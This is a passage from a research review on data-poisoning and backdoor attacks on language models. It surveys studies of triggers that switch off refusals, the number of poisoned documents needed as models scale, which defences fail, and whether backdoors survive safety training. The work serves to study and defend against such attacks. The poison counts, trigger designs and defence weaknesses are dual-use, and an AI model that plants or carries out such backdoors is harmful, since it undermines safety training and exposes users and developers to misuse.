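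Of the two factors, the poisoned data taught only the opening. Harmful continuations followed in 60 to 80% of cases, but they could not have come from the poisoned examples, which contained none. Tan and colleagues describe the trigger as a switch between refusing and complying, which fits the Llama models well.

A further experiment shows that the opening word only partly explains how the trigger works. Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger and the "Sure" to harmless ones. With more than 150 poisoned examples, the smaller Llama model still began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure", but it gave unsafe answers far less often than when the training data included harmful requests. About 20% of its triggered answers were unsafe, compared with about 5% without the trigger. Training on harmful requests must therefore have changed something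 besides the first word, possibly the refusal signal, but Tan and colleagues did not look inside the models.

After about 50 poisoned examples with harmful requests, GPT-3.5 instead wrote "Sure" and stopped, and almost none of its answers were harmful. Tan and colleagues attribute this to its stronger safety training, which they think has separated agreeing to a request from answering it. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 learned to reproduce the poisoned examples exactly, since they also end after one word. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, ten harmful examples were enough to undo the same model's refusals, so its safety training was not especially hard to overcome.

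### A trigger in the model's own answer

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that appears in one of the model's own earlier answers instead of the user's text. The trigger is an ordinary word. The attacker first asks a harmless question that is likely to make the model use it, then makes the harmful request in the next turn.

They fine-tuned four open chat models, each on 1,000 conversations. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the model complied with a harmful request after the trigger in 50 of these conversations. Another 50 repeated the same questions and requests without the trigger and ended in a refusal. The other 900 were harmless. The table shows how often the models then complied with new harmful requests in three situations.

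| Model, 5% poisoning rate | Trigger appeared | Question meant to draw out the trigger, but it did not appear | After an unrelated harmless exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 93.8% | 11.1% | 2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 100% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 100% | 17.3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8% | 0% | 0% |

At poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, the success rates ranged from 88 to 100%. After an ordinary exchange, the models still refused nearly every harmful request (last column), which rules out a general loss of safety. In another control, Zhang and colleagues followed the trigger with a harmless request, and at least 97% of these conversations stayed free of harmful content. Scores on a test of general chat ability changed little.

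The middle column is a stricter control because the conversation begins with the same kind of question and lacks only the trigger word. Gemma still complied with about one in six harmful requests in this condition. It may have learned to respond to related words or to the subject of the question, so the backdoor was broader than the attacker intended.

The success rates count only conversations in which the trigger appeared. The published percentages are consistent with 100 test conversations per model, with the trigger appearing in 64 for Llama 2 and 25 for Gemma. Even if Gemma complied in all 25, the attack's true success rate on Gemma could be as low as about 86%. The tests used fixed rules, rather than a person or another model, to identify refusals, so some answers counted as successes may have neither refused nor helped.

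An attacker would also need the word to appear. In a separate test, five carefully chosen questions made it appear every time, so Zhang and colleagues treat the success rates as those of the complete attack. This assumption is plausible, but they did not combine the five questions with harmful requests.

The attack also worked against defences that look for triggers in the user's messages. It still succeeded at least 71% of the time when defenders removed odd words, translated the messages into German and back, or checked how the model reacted to an added word. Storing the model's weights at lower precision was no more effective.

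Zhang and colleagues then estimated the backdoored Llama 2 model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and used it to measure the refusal signal in 100 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair had the same harmful request and the same earlier answer from the model, except that one answer contained the trigger and the other had an ordinary word in its place. At the final layer, the average projection onto the refusal direction was 71.04 without the trigger and 67.89 with it. The projection fell in 95 of the 100 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance.

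The drop is consistent but small, at about 4%. Zhang and colleagues do not report the projection for a harmless request, so it is hard to tell whether 3 points are enough to turn a refusal into an answer. They also did not restore the missing part of the signal to see whether the refusals returned. Nor did they repeat the measurement on an unpoisoned Llama 2, where swapping one word for another might also shift the projection. The result fits the idea that the trigger suppresses refusal, but does not show that this suppression makes the model comply.

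### Many attacks on the same models

The studies so far each tested one kind of backdoor. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing different kinds, with over 200 experiments on eight attack methods. Five poison the fine-tuning data, with triggers ranging from a rare word to a phrase about the current year. One edits the weights directly. The other two act only while the model is running, by changing its activations or placing misleading examples in the prompt.

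The training data for the jailbreak experiments contained 400 harmful requests that included a trigger and were paired with harmful answers, and 400 harmful requests that had no trigger and were paired with refusals. The table shows the share of test requests that each model answered. The columns for poisoned models average the results of the five data-poisoning attacks.

| Model | Original, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
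|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 21% | 34% | 84% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 11% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 34% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 84% | 58% | 89% |

The last two columns differ by 50 points for the smaller Llama 2 model and 79 for the larger one. Mistral already answered most harmful requests before it was poisoned, and the refusals in the training data made it safer when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, it was about as compliant as the original model, so the attack's 89% success rate greatly overstates what the attacker gained.

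The figures for the original models also depend heavily on the test. Qi and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 model requests from the same collection, AdvBench, and it complied with none of them. Li and colleagues report a compliance rate of 21%, probably because they counted some answers as compliance that Qi and colleagues would not have.

Li and colleagues state that even backdoors with low success rates greatly increase compliance with harmful requests. They do not say how low, and every jailbreak backdoor in the table had a success rate of at least 79%. Their results do support the narrower claim that a trigger which works badly for one target behaviour can work well for switching off refusals. The phrase about the current year succeeded in only 5 to 13% of cases when used to trigger negative writing, but in 79 to 93% when used to trigger compliance with harmful requests. This fits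 the idea of a switch, because the model has to learn a new way of writing to be negative but only has to stop refusing to comply with harmful requests.

The method that changes activations had less consistent results. It raised compliance from 24% to 51% in the smaller Llama 2 model when the model wrote free-form answers, but had no such effect in the larger Llama 2 model or in Llama 3, so a weak attack does not always increase compliance.

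Increasing the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400 raised the success rates of three of the data-poisoning attacks only a little, from 81–86% to 88–95%.

Most defences failed against the jailbreak backdoors. In Li and colleagues' main results, these backdoors had an average success rate of 84% without a defence. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also left the rate at 84%, so it made practically no difference, and several other methods did about as well. Only CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes, did much better, cutting the rate to 42%. The paper reports that fine-tuning lowered the rate from 96%, but that starting figure appears to be an error, because the "no defence" figures given with it are identical to those for sentiment classification elsewhere in the paper.

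CleanGen reduced the success rate from 84% to 0.1% for backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues point out that such a backdoor always produces the same sentence, which is easy to detect or overwrite, whereas a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests produces a different answer to each one.

### Why one early experiment failed

Four studies had now planted working jailbreak backdoors using only supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr had failed to do this, even at a poisoning rate of 10%, and concluded that reinforcement learning made their backdoor generalise. The table compares the experiments.

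| Study | Starting model | Poisoned examples | Answer in the poisoned examples | Compliance with and without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Pretrained Llama 2 | About 4,250 | The worse of two existing answers | No backdoor on new requests |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 100 | Harmful | 63%, 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Four chat models | 400 | Harmful | 84 to 90%, 10 to 58% |
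| Tan and colleagues | Two Llama 3 chat models | About 50 | "Sure" | 60 to 80%, mostly below 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four chat models | 50 | Harmful | 84 to 100%, 0 to 2% |

The later results contradict the general conclusion by showing that a jailbreak backdoor can spread to new requests without reinforcement learning. The failed experiment's result may still be correct, because that experiment differed from the others in several ways.

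A few explanations can be ruled out. Rando and Tramèr used far more poisoned examples than anybody else in the table, so a shortage of examples was not the problem. Li and colleagues succeeded with a Llama 2 model of the same size, so neither the model family nor the size prevents such a backdoor. Long training isn't necessary either, since Tan and colleagues went through their data only once.

The starting model is a strong candidate explanation. Rando and Tramèr began with a pretrained model that had not yet learned to refuse, so their fine-tuning had to teach it safe behaviour and the exception to it at the same time. The other four groups started with chat models, which already had a refusal habit that a trigger could turn off. The "Sure" experiment supports this explanation, because its poisoned examples would have had little to activate in a model without that habit.

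The poisoned answers may matter just as much. Some of Rando and Tramèr's were probably too mild to count as compliance, so no consistent behaviour followed the trigger in their training data. Qi and colleagues also took their examples from a collection by Anthropic, but checked by hand that every one was harmful. Tan and colleagues used harmless but identical answers. A model may learn clear and uniform compliance after the trigger more easily than a vague tendency towards worse answers.

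Differences in testing probably explain less. Rando and Tramèr reported average harmlessness scores, while the others counted compliant or fully harmful answers. An average could hide a backdoor that works on a few requests, but it is unlikely to hide one that works on 80% of them. None of the tests was very demanding. Li and colleagues, for example, took their training and test requests from the same collection, so these high success rates do not show how well the backdoors would work on very different kinds of harmful request.

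None of the five studies varied the starting model and the poisoned answers separately. To do so, one could fine-tune the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 on Rando and Tramèr's data, repeat both runs with fully compliant answers, and score all four models the same way. If only the chat models acquired the backdoor, their habit of refusing would be the likely cause. If only the models trained on fully compliant answers acquired it, the cause would be the data.

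## 2024 to 2025: whether larger models are easier to backdoor

Studies up to the end of 2023 gave no clear answer on model size. Wan and colleagues found larger models easier to poison in one experiment and harder in another, and Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Part of the trouble is that "larger models are more exposed" can mean four different things:

- Larger models learn more from each poisoned example.
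- The poison count that an attacker needs does not grow with the training set.
- Backdoors last longer in larger models.
- A trigger that gets past the refusals of a more capable model exposes more.

Larger models could be easier to backdoor whether or not the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the training set. Let c(N, D) be the smallest number of poisoned examples that plants a working backdoor in a model with N parameters and D clean training examples. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, c falls as N rises with D fixed. If the number needed does not grow with the training set, c stays level as D rises with N fixed. Developers usually increase N and D together, and comparing small and large models trained this way cannot separate the two effects. The effects might cancel out if the extra clean data dilutes the poison but the larger model learns more from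 each poisoned example.

The value of c can't be used to infer persistence, which depends on what later training does to a backdoor that already works, or exposure, which depends on what the model can do.

### The same data for 24 models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 open chat models from eight series, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. All had already had safety training. Each fine-tuning set contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2%) were poisoned, and each model went through its set five times.

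One kind of training set mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. Another mixed similar passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. Only the programming set planted a backdoor, which was triggered by the year in the prompt. The example answer was safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but contained a common web security hole if it gave 2025.

The Biden questions resemble the topic triggers that Yan and colleagues used. But Bowen and colleagues imagined a company that collects one-sided news articles by mistake. They tested the models only on questions about Biden, so their score can't show whether the models were hostile only to him.

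GPT-4o mini rated the answers. Harmfulness scores ran from 0 to 1, and the other two scores from −1 to 1. From each score, the researchers subtracted what the same model had scored before fine-tuning, and fitted this equation to the differences:

learned score = α + γ + β log N

α is a constant for each model series, γ is a constant for each poisoning rate, and N is the number of parameters. A positive β means larger models in the same series learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. The last column of the table assumes a natural logarithm.

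| Fine-tuning data | Trigger | β after five passes | p-value | Predicted rise in score for ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | None | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Hostile answers on Biden | None | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Insecure code | The year | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if model size made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, the two results without a trigger are significant. The backdoor result was not significant after any of the five passes, although it came close after the second, with a p-value of 0.056. The study is fairly good evidence that larger models learn more from poisoned data in general, but it is only suggestive about backdoors, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge.

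Even the significant results are hard to interpret, because the scores also depend on ability. An answer was rated very harmful only if it was specific and convincing as well as compliant. Bowen and colleagues wanted this because a model must be both willing and able to cause harm. But suppose 50 poisoned examples make a small and a large model comply with the same share of harmful requests. The large model writes better answers, so it gets a higher score and appears to have learned more. Subtracting the earlier score doesn't correct for this, because a model that refuses gets a score near zero however capable it is. The Biden score also depends on how persuasive an answer is, and the code score on the quality of the code.

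Another problem with the code score is that its published formula gives very bad safe code the same top mark as very good insecure code. The paper's description of the scale says that a useless answer scores zero, so the formula may contain a misprint. If it doesn't, the only result that involves a trigger is unreliable.

The fine-tuning method may also matter. Yan and colleagues found a size effect when they trained only a small set of added parameters, but hardly any when they trained all the parameters. Bowen and colleagues used only the first kind of training. They think full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, but they did not try it.

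The exception was Google's Gemma-2, whose larger versions learned less from the harmful answers and the Biden answers than the smaller ones did. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this and singled out Gemma-2 after seeing the results. The most extreme of eight series will usually look more extreme than it really is, so they used a statistical method that pulls its estimate back towards the average of the other series. The corrected slope was still negative, at −0.063 for harmful answers (with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative) and −0.141 for Biden (over 99.9%). For the code backdoor, the probability of a negative slope was only 64%.

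The paper offers two explanations for Gemma-2's trend. It may result from distillation, which means training a model to imitate a larger one, or the smallest version may be unusually easy to poison, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison. The smallest version did learn more from the poisoned data than other models of its size.

Without Gemma-2, the size effect for the code backdoor becomes significant from the second pass onwards. This is weak evidence for the effect, because removing the one series that contradicts a trend will strengthen almost any trend. The 24 models also come from only eight series. Models in the same series share much of their training data and methods, so the 24 models are closer to eight independent tests than to 24.

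Bowen and colleagues also found that the moderation system on OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked some poisoned jobs and let others through.

### 250 documents at every size

The lowest poisoning rate in that study was 0.5%, which would be an enormous amount of text in a pretraining corpus. Souly and colleagues used far lower rates, and used more clean data for larger models, as a developer would. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. An influential 2022 study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data had recommended the 20-token ratio.

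This made eight combinations of model size and data. For each one, the researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They trained three models for each setup, using different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish after the trigger as the target behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a jailbreak backdoor at that stage, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse and will continue a harmful text as readily as any other.

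The researchers tested the models on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, above their threshold of 50 for a successful attack. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in small and large models, especially with 500 documents.

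The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a poisoning rate of

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Earlier work on pretraining had assumed a rate of 0.1%. For the same model, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, or

260,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

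This is about 620 times as many as the attack needed. The next table repeats the calculation for the other sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

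If success depended on the poisoning rate, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. The experiment rules this out for backdoors that make a model output gibberish. The researchers tried only three counts, so the required number may still differ somewhat between models. The minimum lies between 100 and 250, and it could be 110 for one model and 240 for another, but that difference would be small compared with the 22-fold increase in clean data.

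### Why clean data dilutes so little

Comparing the four main sizes doesn't show whether larger models learn more from each poisoned document, because the larger models also trained on more data. In extra runs, the smaller models trained on half and on double the usual text, with the number of poisoned documents unchanged. The attack worked about equally well at each size despite this fourfold difference in clean data. If the clean data diluted the poison very little, the larger models had little dilution to make up for. The simplest reading is that neither size nor clean data mattered much.

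Souly and colleagues lean towards a different reading. They argue that if extra clean data weakens the poison even slightly, larger models must learn more from each poisoned document, which would agree with Bowen and colleagues. This is possible, but Souly and colleagues' results do not show that extra clean data weakens the poison.

Clean data probably has little effect on a backdoor because almost none of it contains the trigger. Kurita and colleagues calculated that a training step changes a backdoor only if its gradient overlaps with that of the poisoning loss. A clean document unrelated to the trigger should therefore hardly change the backdoor, so even a billion such documents can fail to undo the effect of a few hundred poisoned ones.

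Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that took less compute, continuing the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. In another test, they added the same poisoned data about a quarter of the way through pretraining, about halfway through, and just before the end. The attack took hold equally fast each time, regardless of how much clean text the model had already trained on.

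The number of poisoned examples needed can still vary, however. Pythia needed more when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update of its weights. In the test with three starting points, every batch consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the attack became strong after four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and that packing poisoned examples into fewer batches therefore makes each one less effective.

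They conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to insert poison while the attacker still needs about the same number of poisoned documents. This would be true even if larger models were no more susceptible. The extra opportunity may not matter much in practice, because anyone with a website can publish 250 pages, and the harder part is probably getting them through the developer's filters.

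It is unknown whether the count stays level at the scale of current models. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. The experiment's four main model sizes spanned a similar ratio, from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens.

### Triggers in models trained on trillions of tokens

A French project came closer to that scale. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted harmless backdoors in a family of French and English models so that other researchers could study them. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. One trigger was meant to switch the output from English to French, and another from English to German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, which the models trained on only once. The researchers then tested the triggers on 1,000 documents from a newer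 web crawl.

| Parameters | Switched to French | Switched to German | Trigger share of training tokens, relative to the 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% | 1.3 |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% | 1 |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% | 2 |

The first two rows are the most informative. The 8-billion-parameter model saw the same number of poisoned examples as the smallest model, mixed into more clean text, yet it failed to switch in fewer than one case in fifty, compared with about one in ten for the smallest. This is the clearest sign that a larger model learns a triggered backdoor better from the same number of poisoned examples. The largest model's result is weaker evidence because there was little room left to improve, and it trained on about half as much text as the 8-billion-parameter model, so its small improvement could come from the poisoned examples being less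 diluted.

The experiment compares only three models, and Godey and colleagues changed the mixture of training data between them. They report how often the models switched language after the trigger, but not how often the models switched without it. The experiment also does not test whether a few hundred poisoned documents would be enough in trillions of tokens, because it used 25,600, about a hundred times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. Three of the researchers who worked on the 72 models provided the poisoned data from the UK AI Security Institute, so the two studies are not fully independent.

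*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then gave the models clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With the stronger of two attack designs, the backdoor survived this later training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the attack succeeded more often in larger models. The poisoned models scored within one point of an unpoisoned model on general tests.

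The study suggests that larger models retain a rare association better through later training, rather than learning it better in the first place. But at a fixed poisoning rate, a model that trains on more text also sees more poisoned documents. If the larger models trained on more text, the attack's higher success rate might come from their seeing more poisoned documents.

### Refusals, with one size of Llama

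Gibberish and a change of language are easy to measure, but neither involves a model doing something it would normally refuse to do. Souly and colleagues separately tested whether a backdoor could cause that, by fine-tuning two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned examples paired harmful requests that contained the trigger with harmful answers. The data also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, and the rest was harmless.

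For Llama, they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. To summarise the results, they had a computer search for a simple formula that fits them:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the poison count. As b rises, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero, and dataset size stops mattering. According to this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If success depended on the poisoning rate instead, the larger dataset would need 3,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well over this range, so this one only describes their data.

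The backdoor was also precise. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 contained the trigger, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it. It refused 93% of harmful requests that contained a lookalike of the trigger.

The same model lost some general ability, with its score on an easy science test falling from 95% to 75%. A copy fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%, so the backdoor did not cause the drop. The researchers suspect the cause was the harmless part of the data, which contained no multiple-choice questions like those in the test. A user who compared the poisoned model only with the original might still have become suspicious.

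GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high success rate. This isn't clear evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI doesn't publish how large GPT-3.5 is or how its fine-tuning service works, and either could explain the difference.

The learning rate can change how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to switch to German after the trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. With the dataset fixed at 1,000 examples, the required number ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, and lower rates required more. Comparisons between models of different sizes are therefore fair only if the learning rates are also comparable.

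The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant when they are scattered through the dataset, but when all of them came first, training on the clean examples that followed gradually eroded the backdoor.

Tan and colleagues, who paired their trigger with a one-word answer, found that extra clean data can help the attacker. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, their poisoned GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to about 15% of harmful requests without the trigger. With 2,500 examples and the same number poisoned, the figure was close to zero. The added clean data had restored the model's usual refusals, which would have made the tampering harder to notice. However, the trigger did not make GPT-3.5 give harmful answers in that experiment.

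Souly and colleagues didn't combine their two main results in one experiment. Their gibberish backdoor worked across a range of model sizes but didn't involve refusals. They also showed a jailbreak backdoor working across a range of dataset sizes, but only in one size of Llama and one commercial model of unknown size. Nobody has shown that 250 web documents can make a finished chat model comply with harmful requests, at 13 billion parameters or any other size. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is similarly cautious, accepting that the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible, but not that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

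### Size is not the same as capability

Several studies found that larger models are not consistently easier to backdoor, and are sometimes harder. Tan and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned examples to plant a jailbreak backdoor in Llama models with either 1 or 8 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues, who poisoned preference data, found larger models more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. Li and colleagues concluded that larger models better resist backdoors planted by editing the weights directly.

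Bowen and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models were another counterexample to the claim that larger models are easier to backdoor. Most of the four models they tested did not learn the code backdoor at all, but GPT-4o mini, the small version of GPT-4o, learned it moderately well at a poisoning rate of 2%.

These results can all be true, because the attacks depend on different abilities. A backdoor that makes a chat model say "Sure" relies on a tendency to answer that even a small model has. Slanted opinions and insecure code that still runs take more skill to produce, so a larger model might learn them sooner. Weight editing is a different kind of attack that doesn't depend on the number of poisoned examples.

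Nearly all the studies use the number of parameters as a stand-in for capability. The two usually rise together within one series of models, but not always outside it. For example, people preferred the answers of OpenAI's small tuned model to those of the much larger untuned GPT-3. Better data, longer training or distillation can make a model more capable without making it larger.

Bowen and colleagues cite one experiment in which capability clearly mattered. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples written in a cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then consistently produced harmful answers, but the attack failed on GPT-3.5 because it did not learn the cipher. This attack depended on capability because the model had to learn a new skill before the poisoned examples could work, whereas a rare-word trigger requires no such skill.

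The runs with half and double the usual text are a rough test of the reverse case, where capability changes while size stays fixed. A model trained on four times as much text should be noticeably better at predicting language, yet the gibberish backdoor worked about equally well. A proper test would need chat models of the same size but clearly different ability, with the same jailbreak backdoor, the same learning rate and a full range of poison counts. It would also need to score whether a model complied separately from how good its answer was, unlike the scores Bowen and colleagues used.

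There is less evidence on whether backdoors last longer in larger models, and it comes mostly from other experiments. Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which they did, but Hubinger's team had not planted the backdoors during pretraining.

### What a bypassed refusal exposes

A jailbreak backdoor that works 80% of the time can enable more harm in the most capable models of 2026 than in a small open model, because the trigger only unlocks what the model can already do. Developers have begun to measure these capabilities directly. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on its safety tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are versions of one model. A spokesperson explained in Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* that the two have the same capabilities and differ only in what their safeguards allow.

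In the system card's tests of skills such as writing programs that exploit security holes, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detect such requests and pass them to the earlier model. Anthropic judged that the model does not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have ample resources. The successors to both versions follow the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

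This assessment supports the claim that a more capable model has more harmful abilities to expose, without assuming anything about size. None of the tests involved a backdoor, and the company was assessing its own model, though it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger to its customers.

A backdoor in Fable 5 would not necessarily give an attacker all of that ability either. Classifiers separate from the model's own refusals pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8. A trigger that switched off the refusals would leave the classifiers running, and the attacker would have to get past them too. When someone downloads an open model and runs it without classifiers, its refusals are the only safeguard, so the danger from a jailbreak backdoor grows as open models become more capable.

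## 2024 to 2026: whether later safety training removes a backdoor

An attacker who poisons web pages needs the backdoor to survive all the training that follows pretraining, including safety training. If the attacker instead publishes a poisoned chat model, the model already refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, but the backdoor may still have to survive realignment, in which a careful user puts the model through safety training again.

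Earlier tests of whether backdoors persist are little help with either case, because the later training in those tests taught the model a task and did not aim to remove bad behaviour. The 2017 road-sign network kept part of its backdoor after retraining, and the poisoned BERT of 2020 kept nearly all of its backdoor on some tasks.

### Why a backdoor may last, and why it may fade

The developer doesn't know the trigger, so the harmful requests in the safety data will almost never contain it. The model learns little from harmful requests without the trigger because it already tends to refuse them. Suppose, for simplicity, that a refusal is a single token to which the model gives probability p. The loss is −log p, and each example pushes the model towards refusing with a strength proportional to 1 − p. A backdoored model might refuse an ordinary harmful request with p = 0.98, which gives a push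 of 0.02. If the same request included the trigger, p might be 0.10 and the push 0.90, which is 45 times as strong.

A backdoor can still fade during safety training, because the same weights handle inputs with and without the trigger. Training that strengthens the refusal of a harmful request may also strengthen the refusal of the same request with the trigger added. Suppose the request produces a refusal signal of strength 5 and the trigger subtracts 7. The result is negative, so the model complies. If safety training raises the signal to 8, the trigger leaves 1 and the model refuses, even though the new data never contained the trigger. Real networks are more complicated, but the example suggests that the effect of safety training depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. A stronger refusal signal can defeat a jailbreak backdoor but has no obvious effect on one that makes the model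 write gibberish.

The stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor should matter too. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned to refuse anything, so safety training changes it considerably. A chat model poisoned by fine-tuning may still refuse ordinary harmful requests, so realignment has less to correct.

According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found in January 2024 that planted backdoors could survive standard safety training, and did so more often in larger models. Those backdoors did not come from pretraining data, the part of training that an outsider can most easily reach.

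### Poisoned pretraining followed by safety training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. (This is Yiming Zhang's team, not the one that put the trigger in the model's own answer.) They trained models with 604 million and 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, using the code of OLMo, the forerunner of Olmo 3. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned in the main experiments. The poisoned documents looked like chats and were placed at random in the corpus. The attacker had no influence on later training and did not know the finished model's chat format.

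After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and on safe answers from Anthropic's preference data, then applied direct preference optimisation to the same material. They did not use reinforcement learning. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages, compared with an unpoisoned model. This definition is lenient, since an attack can meet it and still fail most of the time.

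They tried four target behaviours, each in its own set of models:

- **Gibberish.** The trigger should make the model write random characters. After both stages, poisoned models did so for up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they wrote gibberish no more often than unpoisoned models.
- **Repeating the prompt.** The trigger should make the model copy out its own input, which may include a company's confidential instructions. The researchers measured the share of the prompt that the model gave away. In the larger models, the trigger extracted more than a hand-written request for the prompt extracted from unpoisoned models. In the smallest, it extracted slightly less.
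- **Slanted beliefs.** The model should prefer one product to its rival, or believe a false comparison, such as that California is larger than Texas. After both stages, poisoned models leaned consistently towards the attacker's choice on new questions about 100 such pairs. This attack had no trigger.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** This was the jailbreak backdoor, and it did not measurably persist. With the trigger, poisoned models gave no consistently higher share of unsafe answers than unpoisoned ones.

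The failed attack is the most relevant to the fear that a few web pages could switch off a chat model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that conventional safety training overwrote the backdoor, a result they contrast with the January 2024 finding.

Their own samples make that conclusion less certain. The trigger still changed the answers a great deal, and many became incoherent. In one published pair, the unpoisoned model refers the user to a professional, while the poisoned model gives a muddled answer with hints of unsafe advice. A harmful-content classifier will probably label such text safe, so the unsafe-answer rate cannot distinguish a model that has regained its refusals from one that has lost them but cannot write a usable answer.

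These models were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's usual training data. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, and they leave open whether a more capable model would learn it from enough poisoned data.

Another possible reason is that the trigger carried little information during pretraining. A pretrained model tends to comply with or without the trigger, so using it hardly improves the model's predictions. In the gibberish attack, only the trigger indicates that random characters will follow, so a model that ignores it has a high loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because the incoherent answers show that the models had learned something about the trigger.

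The gibberish backdoor also survived at much lower poisoning rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still had a clear effect after both stages at 0.001%, or a million tokens. The researchers tried these lower rates only with gibberish, their most potent attack, so the 0.001% figure does not apply to the other three.

Models of all five sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that extracts the prompt. For the other attacks, vulnerability showed no clear pattern with size.

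### Clean training wears a backdoor down

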